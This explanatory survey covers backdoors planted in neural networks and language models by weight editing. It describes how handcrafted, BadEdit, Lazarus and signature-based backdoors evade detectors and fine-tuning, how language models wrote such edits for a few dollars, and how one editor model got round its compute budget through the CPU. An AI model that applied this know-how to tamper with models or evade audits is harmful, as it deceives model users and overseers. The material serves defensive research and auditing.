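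Hong and colleagues exploited this weakness. On MNIST, checkerboard triggers larger than 12 × 12 pixels cut the detection rate to 10% or less, while the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. They could also evade detection by making the trigger slightly unreliable. Neural Cleanse detected nothing when they used an 8 × 8 trigger with a 93% success rate. The search requires a patch that works on 99% of images, so it may have to add pixels to a trigger that works on only 93%.

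Larger triggers can also help poisoned models evade detection, so this advantage is not specific to handcrafting. A 12 × 12 square covers 18% of an MNIST image, and Wang and colleagues had already reported that they could detect triggers in poisoned MNIST models only up to that size. On a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, they detected triggers that covered as much as 39% of the image. MNIST was therefore a favorable dataset for this evasion. A person would also easily notice a checkerboard of that size.

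The unreliable trigger is more worrying because the attacker loses very little by using it. A defender could respond by searching for patches that work on, say, 90% of images. Wang and colleagues found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold, so this search might work until the attacker lowered the trigger's success rate again.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

A user can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which may overwrite the attacker's changes. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their models for five passes over the whole test set. In the worst case, a checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 97% to 88%. For the poisoned version of the same model, it fell from 98% to 82%.

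This resilience is a little surprising, because a backdoor that depends on a few neurons can be fragile. Wang and colleagues retrained two face recognizers that an earlier attack had backdoored through specific neurons. One pass over a small set of clean images cut attack success from 99.9% to 10.9% on one model and from 97.6% to zero on the other. On four models with ordinary poisoned backdoors, the same retraining left attack success above 93%. The guard bias is meant to prevent such drops, but Hong and colleagues used it in every model they fine-tuned, so their results don't show how much of the resilience it provides.

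Fine-tuning often restored the accuracy lost in the edit, so an attacker can remove even that small sign of tampering by fine-tuning the model before delivering it. Hong and colleagues concede that long enough retraining removes any backdoor because it amounts to training the model from scratch, but customers outsource training to avoid that expense.

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons or filters that are least active on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor occupies otherwise idle parts of the network, and then fine-tunes what is left. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), this eliminated most backdoors that had a specific target label. Hong and colleagues designed their backdoor to survive fine-pruning by avoiding filters with low activity on clean images. After changing a filter, they tested whether pruning would delete it, and if so they chose another.

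They then pruned the finished models until accuracy had fallen by 5%. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

| dataset and trigger | poisoned | handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98% | 81% |

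Handcrafting did better on SVHN and worse on CIFAR-10, possibly because on CIFAR-10 the attacker had adjusted the trigger instead of the filters. The backdoor then depended on existing filters that happened to respond to the trigger, and pruning could delete some of them.

A backdoor that works 81% of the time is still serious. But the poisoned backdoors, which fine-pruning was designed to remove, mostly survived this test too. The result may be due more to the weakness of fine-pruning on these networks than to the strength of handcrafting.

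### Weight statistics, noise and side effects

The weights in each layer of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, so a crude edit could show up as a few extreme values. Hong and colleagues compared the clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions of the fully connected SVHN model, in which they had changed the largest share of the weights. All three had nearly the same curve, as expected, because the handcrafted edits never exceeded the largest weight already in a layer. However, the curve doesn't show where each weight sits, and comparing the weights position by position would require a reference copy, which a contractor's customer doesn't have.

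Adding random noise to the weights can destroy a backdoor made of many tiny changes, but handcrafted changes are fewer and larger. When Hong and colleagues added enough noise to cut accuracy by 5%, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time. They also tried clipping, which reduces extreme weights to a set limit. Their summary reports the same 98% figure for clipping, but their detailed results include success rates as low as 86%.

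Poisoned models often respond to patterns that the attacker never intended, and a defender can look for these. Hong and colleagues applied an existing reconstruction method to fully connected networks. The patterns it recovered from poisoned models set off the backdoor on 44–97% of images, compared with only 13–19% for handcrafted models. On convolutional CIFAR-10 models, the method did poorly on both kinds, so the results hardly differed.

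The handcrafted models also did better than the poisoned ones on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. For some CIFAR-10 models, the handcrafted version labeled about 62% of these images correctly, compared with 15% for the poisoned version. A customer who ran this test could become more confident in a backdoored model.

### Later attacks that need no data

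In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues removed the need for sample images. They choose one neuron in each layer and turn the first-layer neuron into a switch by setting its weights to zero everywhere outside the trigger area. They leave the weights inside that area unchanged and design the trigger to match, with a white pixel (1) where the weight is positive and a black pixel (0) where it is negative.

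The example uses a patch of nine pixels. Six pixels have positive weights that add up to 2.4, and the other three have negative weights that add up to −1.3. The matching trigger is white on the first six and black on the other three, which gives a sum of 2.4, the highest possible. With a bias of −2.3, the switch outputs 0.1 for the trigger. An all-white patch gives a sum of only 1.1, so the switch outputs zero. The neurons in later layers amplify the 0.1 until it decides the label.

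The attack succeeded on every triggered image, reduced accuracy by less than 3% and evaded six defenses. Cao and colleagues call it provably undetectable, but their proofs cover particular defenses, such as Neural Cleanse, under certain assumptions. A defender who knew the method could look for first-layer neurons whose weights are nonzero only in one small patch.

The method fails on vision transformers, newer image models that cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. When Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried it on one in *DF-LoGiT*, accuracy fell to 2% and the trigger never worked. In their own attack, an early layer writes the trigger signal into one entry of the vector that the model uses for its final prediction. The middle layers' weights are edited to leave this entry almost unchanged, and the last layer converts it into a higher score for the target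 class. On a model trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.4% and the attack always succeeded. The edit took about three milliseconds.

Another version of the backdoor activates only when at least two of three small patches are present, much like the AND gate above. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single compact trigger, identified the wrong label (pencil sharpener instead of goldfish). After fine-pruning, two patches still worked 93% of the time. A defense made for vision transformers, which masks a suspicious part of the image, cut the two-patch success rate to 14%. With all three patches present, this defense failed because masking one left the other two, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Shen and colleagues recommend audits and stronger controls on the provenance and integrity of model files.

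### Why there may be no general detector

Hong and colleagues believe no defense will stop all backdoors of this kind. They compare the customer to someone who orders a program from a contractor and receives only the compiled file. Scanners can recognize known malicious code, and other tools can delete code that never runs, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor in a compiled program. A neural network can also compute arbitrary functions, so they expect the same limit to apply.

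They contrast this with adversarial examples, for which researchers have developed defenses with proven guarantees. In that setting, the attacker can change, for instance, 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each, while someone who edits a model can change millions or billions of weights by any amount.

They also cite two results from computer science. Checking whether a network has a given property is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. And some recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, can run any program, so no method can decide certain questions about them. Neither result proves the claim for the models they attacked. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a detector might do well on the backdoors that people actually build. Their image classifiers are not recurrent, and each accepts a finite (though astronomical) number of images,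 so in principle someone could check them all. The claim rests mainly on the analogy and on the defenses they beat. Cryptographers have formally proved that some other backdoors are undetectable, but they designed those backdoors for that purpose.

Hong and colleagues also concede that for any single backdoored network, some defense would detect the backdoor. This is consistent with their main claim, because the defender has to choose tests without knowing the backdoor, while an attacker who knows the tests can adjust the weights until the model passes. They report that this takes fewer than ten attempts.

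Hong and colleagues argue that running every known test would be so expensive that a customer who could afford it would train the model instead. That is plausible for the small classifiers in their experiments, which are cheap to train. It is less convincing for a large language model, because a customer could afford a great many tests and still not come close to affording the training.

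## Language models that edit the weights of other models

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted the kind of fact editing behind PoisonGPT to plant backdoors in language models.

A fact edit attaches a new value to one key, the vector that identifies a subject. A trigger has no single key, because it can appear in any text and a language model's vector for a word depends on the words before it. Li and colleagues therefore took 15 examples of the task they wanted to attack, inserted the rare string "tq" at a random place in each, and calculated a key and value for each. They looked for a weight change that fits all the new pairs while disturbing existing ones as little as possible. They also included the 15 examples without the trigger, paired with their correct answers, so that the edit would respond to "tq" and not to the task.

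The table compares this with ordinary data poisoning on GPT-2 XL. The attacker wants the model to call every movie review containing the trigger negative. The last column gives the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test.

| method | examples | time | attack success rate | unrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | – | – | – | 44.5% |
| training on poisoned data | 67,349 | 2.2 hours | 99.3% | 31.6% |
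| BadEdit | 15 | 2 minutes | 100% | 44.3% |

Li and colleagues report that the edit reduces the model's performance by less than 1%. Some of their tests had little room to show a larger loss, because the original GPT-2 XL labeled only 57.8% of reviews correctly without examples in the prompt, and guessing would get about half. The result with a few examples in the prompt is more convincing because accuracy started much higher, at 86.12%, and was still 86.08% after the edit. The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on the full set of clean reviews, with an attack success rate of 100% on GPT-2 XL and 89% on GPT-J.

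An expert still had to design the attack. Li and colleagues derived the update formula, and they chose which layers to edit using the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts. The choice of layer did not have to be precise. On GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35, but much less often in the first ten layers and the last five.

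### Weight-space programming

In November 2026 several groups reported that a language model could make such choices itself. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) published the first report, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which was not about attacks. They gave the raw weights of other networks to GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. In what they call weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model works out what a network's weights compute and writes new ones without a training loop. Astra read the 17,253 weights of a small network and correctly named the video game the network had learned to play. It also changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, and that model's score on a set of math problems then rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

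Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a smart human researcher could have done all of this. The game network's inputs had labels such as "agent", and three lines of code were enough to show which parts of the screen the network responded to. The Qwen model seemed bad at math because a known fault trapped it in loops on long answers, and Astra's edit fixed that fault. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs but finds their eight experiments uneven. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rely on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

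Writing a network from scratch is also different from altering a trained one. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examines 21 of the language-task networks that Takehi and colleagues released. In these, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The networks were ordinary programs translated into weights and looked nothing like trained networks. In the *WeightBench* (2026) tests, language models could write small control networks but lacked the precision to repair a large language model without collateral damage.

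*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that a successful edit may have been "found by search rather than by understanding". This distinction matters less to an attacker, who can use a working edit however it was found, than to someone studying what language models understand about neural networks.

### A backdoor for $1.74

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, used DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, as the attacker and ran it at a low reasoning setting. The targets were three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights: Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

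The target models had to label reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt ended with "Sentiment:", and the trigger was a single section sign (§) directly after it. With the trigger, the edited model should label positive reviews negative and keep its answers to negative reviews unchanged. A crude edit might react to any section sign, so Liu and colleagues also tested five controls. One had no section sign, and another had one inside the review. The other three had near misses after "Sentiment:", such as two section signs in a row.

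DeepSeek Flash received the target's weights, a plain-English description of the backdoor and several hundred labeled reviews. It could run the target on a GPU within a budget, do linear algebra and write changes to the weights, but it could not train the target. Nobody told it which layer to change or what formula to use. In early trials, it sometimes got around the budget by combining saved weights and activations on the CPU, so Liu and colleagues rebuilt the tools to keep them apart. After each session, they discarded the editor and tested the edited weights in a fresh process, so the editor could not secretly help during the test.

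They ran three sessions for each model on movie reviews from IMDb and three on business reviews from Yelp, 18 in all. The average attack success rate was 99.2% on the type of review used for editing and 97.6% on the other type. Before editing, the section sign flipped at most about 5% of positive reviews. The average session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer GPU and cost $1.74 in fees for DeepSeek Flash.

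The editor needed a lot of trial and error, and 171 of its 436 algebra operations failed. Its first edits flipped 67–90% of the triggered reviews but raised the error rate on near misses by 25–55 points. After an average of 3.8 candidate edits per session, the increase was below four points on the type of review used for editing. When edits made on Yelp were tested on IMDb, whose reviews are longer and more varied, errors on the worst near misses rose by about nine to ten points.

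In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor settled on the last layer, where BadEdit had worked poorly, probably because the triggers were in different positions. BadEdit's trigger could be anywhere in the prompt, so the edit had to act early enough for later layers to carry its effect to the answer. Here the trigger is the section sign, which comes immediately before the answer, and by the last layer the model has combined it with the text before it. In one Llama session, the first layer separated the trigger from near misses by a factor of at most five, and the last layer by a factor of 60.

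### A dense edit and a single neuron

DeepSeek Flash wrote the backdoor in two ways. In all but one session, it made a dense edit, which changes nearly every entry in one matrix by a small amount. In a session on SmolLM3-3B, it altered 22.47 million of a matrix's 22.54 million entries, but the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size, changed by only 0.54%.

The edit has the same form as a ROME edit, a column vector u times a row vector v. For the edit to be selective, the dot product of v with the incoming activations must be large for the trigger and close to zero for the controls.

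Suppose a near miss produces the activations (1, 0) and the trigger produces (0.8, 0.6). If v equals the trigger's activations, its dot product is 1 with the trigger and 0.8 with the near miss, so the edit affects the near miss 80% as strongly as the trigger. If v is (0, 1), its dot product with the near miss is zero, and its dot product with the trigger falls to 0.6, which a larger u makes up for.

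The SmolLM3-3B session needed similar corrections, with far longer vectors. One early version flipped every positive review with the trigger but also mislabeled a third of the negative reviews that ended in two spaced section signs. A later version had the wrong sign and flipped nothing. The final version flipped every positive review with the trigger from both sites.

In one session on Llama-3.2-1B, the editor instead rewired a single neuron in the last layer. The neuron stays inactive on ordinary reviews and on text that only resembles the trigger, but when the trigger, a lone section sign, appears, it pushes the answer toward "Negative". It resembles the switches that Hong and colleagues built by hand. Each such neuron has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights, each with 2,048 numbers, so the edit changed 6,144 numbers, or 0.0005% of the model. The attack succeeded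 on 99.8% of positive IMDb reviews and all positive Yelp reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews and on a math test did not change.

This result is cleaner than any from a dense edit to the same model, but the editor found it only once. Nobody knows how often it would occur in more sessions or in larger models.

### What the benchmarks measured

Liu and colleagues ran the edited models on standard benchmarks. The table shows the average change across all 18.

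| test | change |
|---|---|
| seven multiple-choice benchmarks | +0.07 points |
| perplexity on Wikipedia text | +0.43% |
| following instructions | −0.44 points |
| grade-school math, any answer format | −0.91 points |
| grade-school math, required answer format | −1.69 points |

None of these tests puts a lone section sign after "Sentiment:", so they could detect only side effects, and an edit this selective has few. The one edit that DeepSeek Flash made in a middle layer was less selective and lowered its model's math test score by 6.25 points. A tester who knew the original score would have had a fair chance of noticing the drop.

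Small side effects can also cancel out. Liu and colleagues give the example of Llama models on clean reviews from the site that the editor had not used. The edited models mislabeled more positive reviews than the original, by 0.73 percentage points, and fewer negative ones, by 0.55 points. Half of the reviews are positive and half are negative, so the overall error rate rose by

(0.73 − 0.55) / 2 = 0.09 points

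and accuracy fell by the same amount. With about 4,086 reviews in a test set, the models made roughly 15 more mistakes on positive reviews and 11 fewer on negative ones, for a net change of about four. But an average of 46.5 answers per test set had changed. The shifts in the two classes account for only 26 of these. The other 20 or so also cancelled, either within a class or between sessions.

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors for each class separately, which is sensible but would not have helped much here. At Llama's accuracy of about 93%, the sampling error for 2,043 reviews of one class is about 0.56 points, so a tester could easily mistake a shift of 0.73 points for noise. Comparing the two models' answers review by review would show the changes clearly, but it requires the original model, and someone who has the original can compare the files directly.

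They also recommend testing strings that resemble the trigger. A leaky edit is easier to find this way, especially with varied text, but testers would still have to think of putting a section sign after "Sentiment:", which is nearly as hard as guessing the trigger.

The study provides less evidence about weight inspection, because Liu and colleagues did not run a dedicated backdoor detector. They argue that simple statistics on the weights would miss both kinds of edit, since a dense edit barely changes a matrix's norm and the single-neuron edit leaves 99.995% of the model untouched. That is plausible for simple statistics, but Youssef and colleagues found strong traces of rank-one edits in GPT-J, and a neuron rewritten as a switch might stand out from its neighbors. Liu and colleagues would rather rely on file digests and a signed record of a model's lineage than on benchmark scores alone.

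### Editing without running the target

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, made the job harder. The editing models received the target's weights and a description of the backdoor, but no examples of the task and no feedback on the result. They also could not run the target.

The study compares five editors on three targets. The first and smallest is a fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, with a 3 × 3 white patch in the corner as the trigger. The second is ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a slightly larger patch. The third is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model that sorts news articles into four categories. It should answer "Sports" when an article ends with the trigger word "flag".

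All five editors achieved a 100% attack success rate on the digit network with no measurable loss of accuracy. Astra changed only six of the network's roughly 235,000 weights, while the others changed between 913 and 8,475. The digit network was probably the easiest case for an attacker, because handwritten digits rarely reach the corner of the image, so an edit that responds to white pixels there hardly affects ordinary images.

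The other targets were more difficult. In the table, "attack" is the attack success rate and "clean" is clean accuracy.

| editor | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: clean | Qwen: attack | Qwen: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before editing | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
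| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. Several of the other edits did so much damage that an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them. DeepSeek's edit to ResNet-18 made the model label 24% of clean images from other classes as airplanes, the attacker's target class. On Qwen, the edits by Kimi and DeepSeek cut accuracy by 14 and 19 points without producing a working backdoor.

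Smaller edits did not reliably do less damage. DeepSeek's edit to ResNet-18 changed about 30,000 weights, the fewest of the four successful edits, and did the most damage. Hy4 changed 11 million weights in Qwen with almost no effect on its answers.

DeepSeek Flash is also the editor that succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' sessions. It failed badly here, even though its target was smaller than any of theirs. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues let it run the target and correct its own mistakes. Its first attempts in their study were also poor. Feedback seems to have made up for its lack of understanding of the weights, which fits the suspicion that such edits come from search. The need for feedback does little to protect defenders, because anyone who can edit an open model can also run it.

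The table does not show how likely a given request is to succeed. Wang, Lu and Li lacked complete records of repeated attempts, so they compared only the edited models that were returned. A real attacker could keep retrying until an edit passed.

Both studies also use fairly easy tasks. The largest target model has three billion weights, and each backdoor only has to replace one label with another. This is easier than making a model write a working command, which requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

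### Dormant neurons in AI agents

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors of that kind in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Their attack, Lazarus, reuses dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. Hong and colleagues had exploited similar neurons in image classifiers. Lazarus made models with 8 to 31 billion weights produce a planted command by reusing fewer than ten neurons. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a server name, in the user's request or in text the agent reads while working.

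A command of a few words can download and start a much larger program, so the possible harm depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

In the experiments, the planted command was usually harmless and printed a short text. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for terminal work, editing seven neurons using 23 example sessions made the attack succeed at least 98.8% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 84% using about 2,400. The command never appeared in the test sessions without the trigger.

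On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and each of two edited versions completed 37. The sampling error for a test of this size is about five tasks, so the four-task difference is not evidence of tampering.

These success rates come mostly from recorded sessions, in which Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model would predict the command. They acknowledge that this is not the same as letting a backdoored agent work freely. The command also has to match the exact format the agent's software expects. When they trained one edit to work with several formats, the success rate ranged from 26% to 75%, with 40% for a format left out of training. Song (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree that nobody had observed real-world abuse of the technique.

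Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the core idea for this attack in February 2026, and the researchers then spent months developing it into a fixed procedure. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous, but they also attribute it to "a targeted use of Claude Code", so someone presumably directed the agent to work on the problem.

### Looking for the edited neurons

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues tested whether auditors could find their edits in the weights. The auditors were two language models, which inspected 114 edited and 103 clean models one at a time, without a reference copy. Each auditor had up to two hours per model and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

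| auditor | edited models called tampered | edited models called clean | clean models called tampered | clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it never declared a model clean. Opus 5.5 did declare models clean, including 41% of the backdoored ones.

Zeng and colleagues then built an automatic detector from the patterns the auditors had noticed and others expected from their own construction, such as neurons with unusually large weights. Among models held out for testing, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

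This is a good result for a method that needs neither the trigger nor the original model. But Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on only one kind of attack. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and variants of each original could appear in both the training and the test data.

The false alarms would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 contained a Lazarus edit, scanning 1,000 models would flag about 97 clean ones and, most likely, the edited one, so only about 1% of the flagged models would contain the edit. The 9.7% false alarm rate is estimated from three models, so the actual rate could be much lower or higher.

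Zeng and colleagues therefore also advise model-sharing sites to compare each file with the model from which its publisher says it came. Many of these files won't match the original exactly because they are fine-tuned or compressed versions. These legitimate changes usually alter many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus alters a few neurons a lot, so the comparison should work well against Lazarus and the single-neuron edit to Llama. It may work less well against the dense edits that DeepSeek Flash usually made, which also change many weights slightly, particularly if the attacker compresses the model afterward.

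## Backdoors built from digital signatures, which output tests cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier, and that no feasible amount of testing will reveal it as long as secure digital signatures exist. These backdoors differ from the handcrafted ones studied by Hong and colleagues, who had no proof that theirs can escape every defense.

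"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount as input, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has never seen, and the classifier passes because it is accurate. But Snoogle has also built in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It then sells this service to customers whom the bank would otherwise reject.

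### Defining an undetectable backdoor

Let Train be the honest training algorithm. It produces a classifier h that labels each input +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms:

- Backdoor produces a classifier h̃ from the same kind of data, along with a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ close to x for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

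"Close" means within a fixed distance, such as a maximum number of changed entries. The trigger can differ from one input to the next, unlike in most of the attacks on image classifiers.

The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those from Train. Suppose a testing algorithm A examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

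|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

In the Lazarus audit, for example, GPT-6 Astra's advantage was 73 − 1 = 72 percentage points. For a backdoor to be undetectable, every efficient algorithm must have a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, such as the length of a signature in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

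A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if even testers who have the complete model, including all its weights, cannot tell them apart. In both cases, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as the honestly trained one, since otherwise a tester could distinguish them by measuring accuracy.

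### A checksum as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple trigger, a checksum. They divide the input's entries into n groups and secretly choose "odd" or "even" for each group. The checksum holds if every group's parity matches its secret choice. Their formal version counts the entries that are not negative, but the last digits of monetary amounts would also work.

Suppose a loan form contains eight amounts, and the rule adds up their last digits in pairs.

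| last digits | sum | secret choice | match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | odd | yes |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | even | yes |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | odd | no |
| 0 and 9 | 9 | odd | yes |

Adding one cent to either amount in the third pair makes the checksum hold, and no form needs more than four such changes. But about one ordinary form in 16 would satisfy this rule by chance, so a tester would soon notice. With n groups the chance is 2^(−n), and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of about 2,048.

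The attacker adds a small circuit that runs alongside the original network and computes the checksum. If the checksum fails, a switch at the end outputs the original network's answer. If it holds, the switch outputs the sign of one chosen input entry, which the attacker can set to get either answer. Neurons can act as logic gates, so the whole construction is a neural network.

In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Bros (2024) built an online demonstration with small networks that label points on a plane blue or orange. In one example, changing a coordinate in the eighth decimal place turned a blue point orange. The checksum that triggered the backdoor had only 256 possible values, and with one choice of key it also changed the labels of 13 ordinary test points. They put the checksum in the program that runs the network and used a clean network's weights,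 so a hash of the weights alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

Even with a long checksum, anyone who reads the network can learn the rule and use it, and someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out without reading the network.

### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by replacing the checksum with a signature check. They split the input into a message w, a bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a part σ that can hold a signature. The classifier contains only the public key, and the attacker keeps the secret key. Its output is

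- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y together
- h(w, y, σ), the original classifier's answer, otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker chooses y, signs w and y, and writes the signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

A toy version can use RSA, a signature scheme, with tiny numbers. The thousands in the requested amount are the message, the last dollar digit is y (0 to approve, 1 to reject) and the cents are the signature. Let m be twice the number of thousands, plus y. The classifier cubes the cents, divides by 33 and checks whether the remainder equals m. Snoogle's secret key is the exponent 7. To sign m, Snoogle raises m to the seventh power, divides by 33 and uses the remainder as the cents.

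| requested amount | m | remainder from the cents | decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000.00 | 14 | 0 | original classifier decides |
| $7,000.20 | 14 | 14 | approve |
| $8,000.20 | 16 | 14 | original classifier decides |
| $8,000.25 | 16 | 16 | approve |
| $7,001.27 | 15 | 15 | reject |

A customer who has bought the ending .20 for a $7,000 loan can't use it for an $8,000 loan, which needs .25.

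Numbers this small offer no security. A tester could try all 100 possible values for the cents, and anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate the secret exponent. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. Signers also hash the message first, which stops a forger from picking a signature and working backward to a message that fits it.

Real signatures also need much more room. Two digits of cents hold fewer than seven bits, but a signature in Ed25519, a common scheme, has 512. Snoogle could not hide one in the requested amount, but a photograph or scanned document has enough space.

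### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Non-replicable means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

The original and backdoored classifiers can give different answers only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the secret key can't produce one, so every test they run gives the same result on both.

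Reading the weights doesn't help a tester find a triggered input either. Suppose a program could efficiently read a backdoored classifier and find an input on which its output differs from the original's. A forger could then build a classifier around someone else's public key, run the program on it and read a forged signature off the result. If signatures are unforgeable, no such program exists. Neural Cleanse would face a further obstacle, because each message needs its own signature and no single patch would work on all of them.

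However, someone who reads the model may well see that it contains a signature check. Kim told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the check could be a separate piece of code attached to the network. A defender who found the check could delete it. Because running it requires only the public key, they could also run it on past applications to identify the customers who had used Snoogle's service.

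Goldwasser and colleagues describe a less conspicuous check that fits into a four-layer network. It uses a lattice-based signature scheme, in which a signature is valid if several sums of products of message bits and signature bits leave the right remainders after division by a number q. The first layer computes the products. The second adds them up, subtracts the required remainder to get z, and computes sin(πz/q), which is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q. The third layer checks that each result is close to zero, and the fourth checks that all of them passed. They think this looks more like a trained network but can't prove that it is white-box undetectable. They achieve white-box undetectability with a different construction, which tampers with a network's random weights, but that backdoor is replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language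 Models* (2024) instead hides the signature check by scrambling the whole network.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, as benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*. They would not exist if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve. That question was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In October, OpenAI had refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, with an algorithm that Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. But that algorithm still takes longer than any fixed power of the problem's size, so one-way functions may still exist.

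Defenders have little reason to hope that one-way functions don't exist. Secure digital signatures require them, so without them this backdoor would be impossible, but nobody could securely sign a model file either.

A break in one particular signature scheme is more likely, and it would help defenders against backdoors that use that scheme. Anyone who could read the public key in the model and forge a signature could show that the backdoor exists by triggering it. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles meant to withstand quantum computers.

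### Why customers can't resell the trick

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two people, a customer and an outsider, who both have the complete classifier. The customer can also send Snoogle any number of applications and get back triggered versions. Each tries to produce two similar inputs that the classifier labels differently, and the customer may not reuse a triggered input from Snoogle. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy the customer could use, the outsider has one that succeeds almost as often.

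The definition compares two people because many classifiers already make mistakes on slightly altered inputs. The customer might find such a mistake without using the backdoor.

If the customer produced a new input with a valid signature, it would be a forgery, so any success must come from an ordinary mistake in the classifier. The outsider can find those mistakes too, by putting their own public key into a copy of the classifier and following the customer's strategy on it. Whenever the strategy calls for a triggered application, the outsider signs one with their own secret key.

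Snoogle can therefore sell approvals one at a time without giving away the key. Like the customers, the bank can't make a new triggered application, even if it catches a hundred of them, so it can't show what the backdoor would do to a different application.

### Surviving gradient descent

The signature check can survive even if the bank fine-tunes the classifier to try to damage any backdoor. The check never activates on the bank's own data, so with suitable neurons, gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves its weights unchanged. Hong and colleagues' guard bias protects handcrafted backdoors in the same way.

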